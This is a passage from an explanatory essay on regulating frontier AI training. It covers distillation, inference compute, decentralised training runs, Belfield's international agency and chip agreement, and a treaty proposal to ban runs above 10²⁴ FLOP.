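In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the original's training compute. A veto over large training runs would not apply to such a model, even though much of its ability comes from such a run. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) describes smaller companies undercutting leading developers in this way. The major developers forbid it in their terms of service and are working on technical defences.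 A legislature could count the original model's compute toward the threshold, but then a student's small project might exceed it because the training data included a few pages of text from a frontier model.

Models also perform better when they can reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing and proposed threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation. In its illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers at once might take only 10²⁴ FLOP of training if the model does more work on each answer. The developer pays for that extra work every time someone uses the model, which is expensive with millions of customers, but a criminal might need only one good answer.

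One remedy is a capability trigger, a rule that applies once a test shows that a model can, for example, plan a serious cyberattack, however the developer trained it. This targets the danger itself, but the rule may take effect too late. By the time a test finds the capability, the model may already have done harm or been stolen. Belfield prefers compute thresholds for this reason.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains why acting late matters so much. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted its model could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. A trigger would therefore have to apply to copies saved during training, which evaluators would have to test often. Small developers would need testing too, since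 distillation could give them a dangerous model cheaply.

Another fix is a budget for all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a threshold on those runs misses most research compute. A budget would cover the rest, but it would require the audited ledger that Dean and Larsen propose. It would still not limit a competitor that distilled the company's models.

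### Training spread over many sites

Most proposals for outside control assume that a large run takes place in one or a few large data centres. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways this could change. A developer could link several clusters, which they call distributed training, or many independent contributors could lend their chips to a shared run over the internet, which they call decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues warn that both could make runs harder to detect and shut down.

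Distributed training mostly makes outside control harder, not impossible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run spread over sites near 23 gas power plants. Each site would use over 400 megawatts on average, several times what 100,000 H100s use, and would be hard for inspectors to miss. But a landlord or a state government would see only one part of the run, and switching off one site might only slow it. To stop the run, an outsider would need authority over most of the sites or over the developer.

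Decentralised training is harder to control because no single company owns the chips, but it is much smaller. The compute figures for the two 2026 runs below are calculated from the models' sizes and training data.

| Run | Weights | Training compute | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 6×10²² to 6×10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8×10²³ FLOP | About 20 participants, with eight chips each |
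| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6×10²² FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Not published | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | One company, xAI |

In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called its Consilience run the largest distributed pretraining run up to then. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger model that anyone could help train. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, though *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a model that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. *Agora* (2026), the paper on Pluralis-8B, reports that contributors joined and left throughout the 40-day run and that none ever held the whole model. To stop that run, a regulator would have had to find hundreds of people or the company coordinating them.

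Larger attempts are under way. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports training a model with 100 billion weights over the internet at about 65% of data-centre speed. This is a developer's claim and covers only the early part of a training run.

Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the decentralised run Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that decentralised runs have been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Training also becomes less efficient as the number of contributors grows. A run with 10,000 contributors might need six times the compute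 for the same result.

But a decentralised run can be a problem without reaching the frontier. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have performed 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, as much as GPT-4's training used. After two years of progress at g = 3, that much compute would achieve what now takes 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP. Decentralised training therefore limits how low an enforceable threshold can be, while falling compute requirements make low thresholds more important.

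Barnett suggests several measures, including limits on the memory or size of unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that such training produces, and intelligence agencies could search for the organisers. Each measure would intrude on many more people than a rule for a few large data centres, and skilled developers might still avoid detection. Kryś and colleagues think export controls would remain relevant because they would at least make it harder for contributors in restricted countries to get the best chips.

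### Work that moves abroad and rivals that continue

A veto doesn't stop developers it doesn't cover, whether they are domestic competitors or foreign companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years. The example run takes 145 days, not much less than six months, so a government that vetoed it could lose its country's whole lead. That gives officials a strong reason to approve a run they have doubts about.

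A developer might also move its researchers and money to a country that does not restrict training, but it would still need chips there. Belfield proposes using that need to spread similar rules to many countries through two institutions modeled on nuclear ones.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country properly regulates frontier training. It would also promote research and share AI's benefits, giving countries a reason to join besides fear of exclusion. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between governments' AI safety institutes, which would start with joint evaluations and later extend to inspecting data centres.

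The Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give the agency's verdicts some force. Countries whose rules the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in an international register, and random audits would check that nobody had resold it. If the example developer moved abroad and wanted 100,000 new chips, its new host country would first have to adopt risk assessments and audits and have the agency certify them. The developer would then face much the same rules as at home.

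The agreement would be weaker against a country that already had plenty of chips or could make its own. A host that abandoned its rules after delivery would lose future supplies, but could keep using its existing chips for several years. Belfield's later phases would add controls to the chips themselves, but those controls are still years away. Belfield accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy.

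Belfield also considers reducing the number of rivals by having the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project with strict security. Allied developers would then have less reason to race one another. But the project could alarm China, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the project's final phase.

### A treaty to halt the largest runs

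Scher and colleagues, all researchers at MIRI, want a much stricter agreement. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. Their treaty would start with the United States and China, and the two countries would press others to join. It would sort new training runs by size:

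- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The ban would let people keep using existing models, with exemptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. The example run would use 500 times the compute the ban allows. Even DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model that took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, would be too large to train again.

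To enforce its ban, the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days but need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The cap would therefore do little to stop unapproved medium-sized runs, but breaking the ban in one hidden room would be very slow. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The treaty would have covered the hardware of each Covenant-72B participant, who had eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, but not the home computers used to train Pluralis-8B.

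The cap works only if inspectors find nearly all the existing chips. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Anyone who gathered a missing 1% in one place could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that governments must track existing chips as well as new ones. They propose combining sales records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections to find them, but a state might refuse to let its rivals into military data centres.

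The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but without a ban the cap would have to shrink by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, a limit of 16 chips would fall to about five chips after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three years, at which point governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress.

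Verifying a research ban would be difficult. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews and intelligence work would be enough, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, and a ban on human researchers would achieve little if AI systems could do the research. The public would also lose some useful discoveries, since a better training method might help a medical model as much as a general one.

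Critics may worry that a system for tracking chips and interviewing researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be far worse. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, or never arrives, people would live with the surveillance for much less benefit.

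Enforcement is another problem because the treaty would leave existing chips in use. A country that withdrew with 100,000 H100s could finish the example run in 145 days. Other countries would have that long to respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then by disrupting the work in other ways. Such disruption could be very dangerous if the country had nuclear weapons. Destroying the chips and their factories might give other countries a decade or more of warning, but it would also end most uses of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version partly to make agreement possible.

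Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for the treaty, and would also accept a gradual start with transparency and confidence-building. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may think it worth going decades without better AI to reduce that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% may prefer Belfield's slower, less demanding institutions.

Barnett, a co-author of the treaty proposal, gives reasons to start soon that hold even without agreement on the final cap. A government can later end inspections, but it can hardly reverse the release of a dangerous model or make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm. Tracking chips is also easier while most of them are in relatively few large data centres. A chip register like the one Belfield proposes would therefore be useful under either plan, and governments could start it before deciding which training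 runs to forbid.
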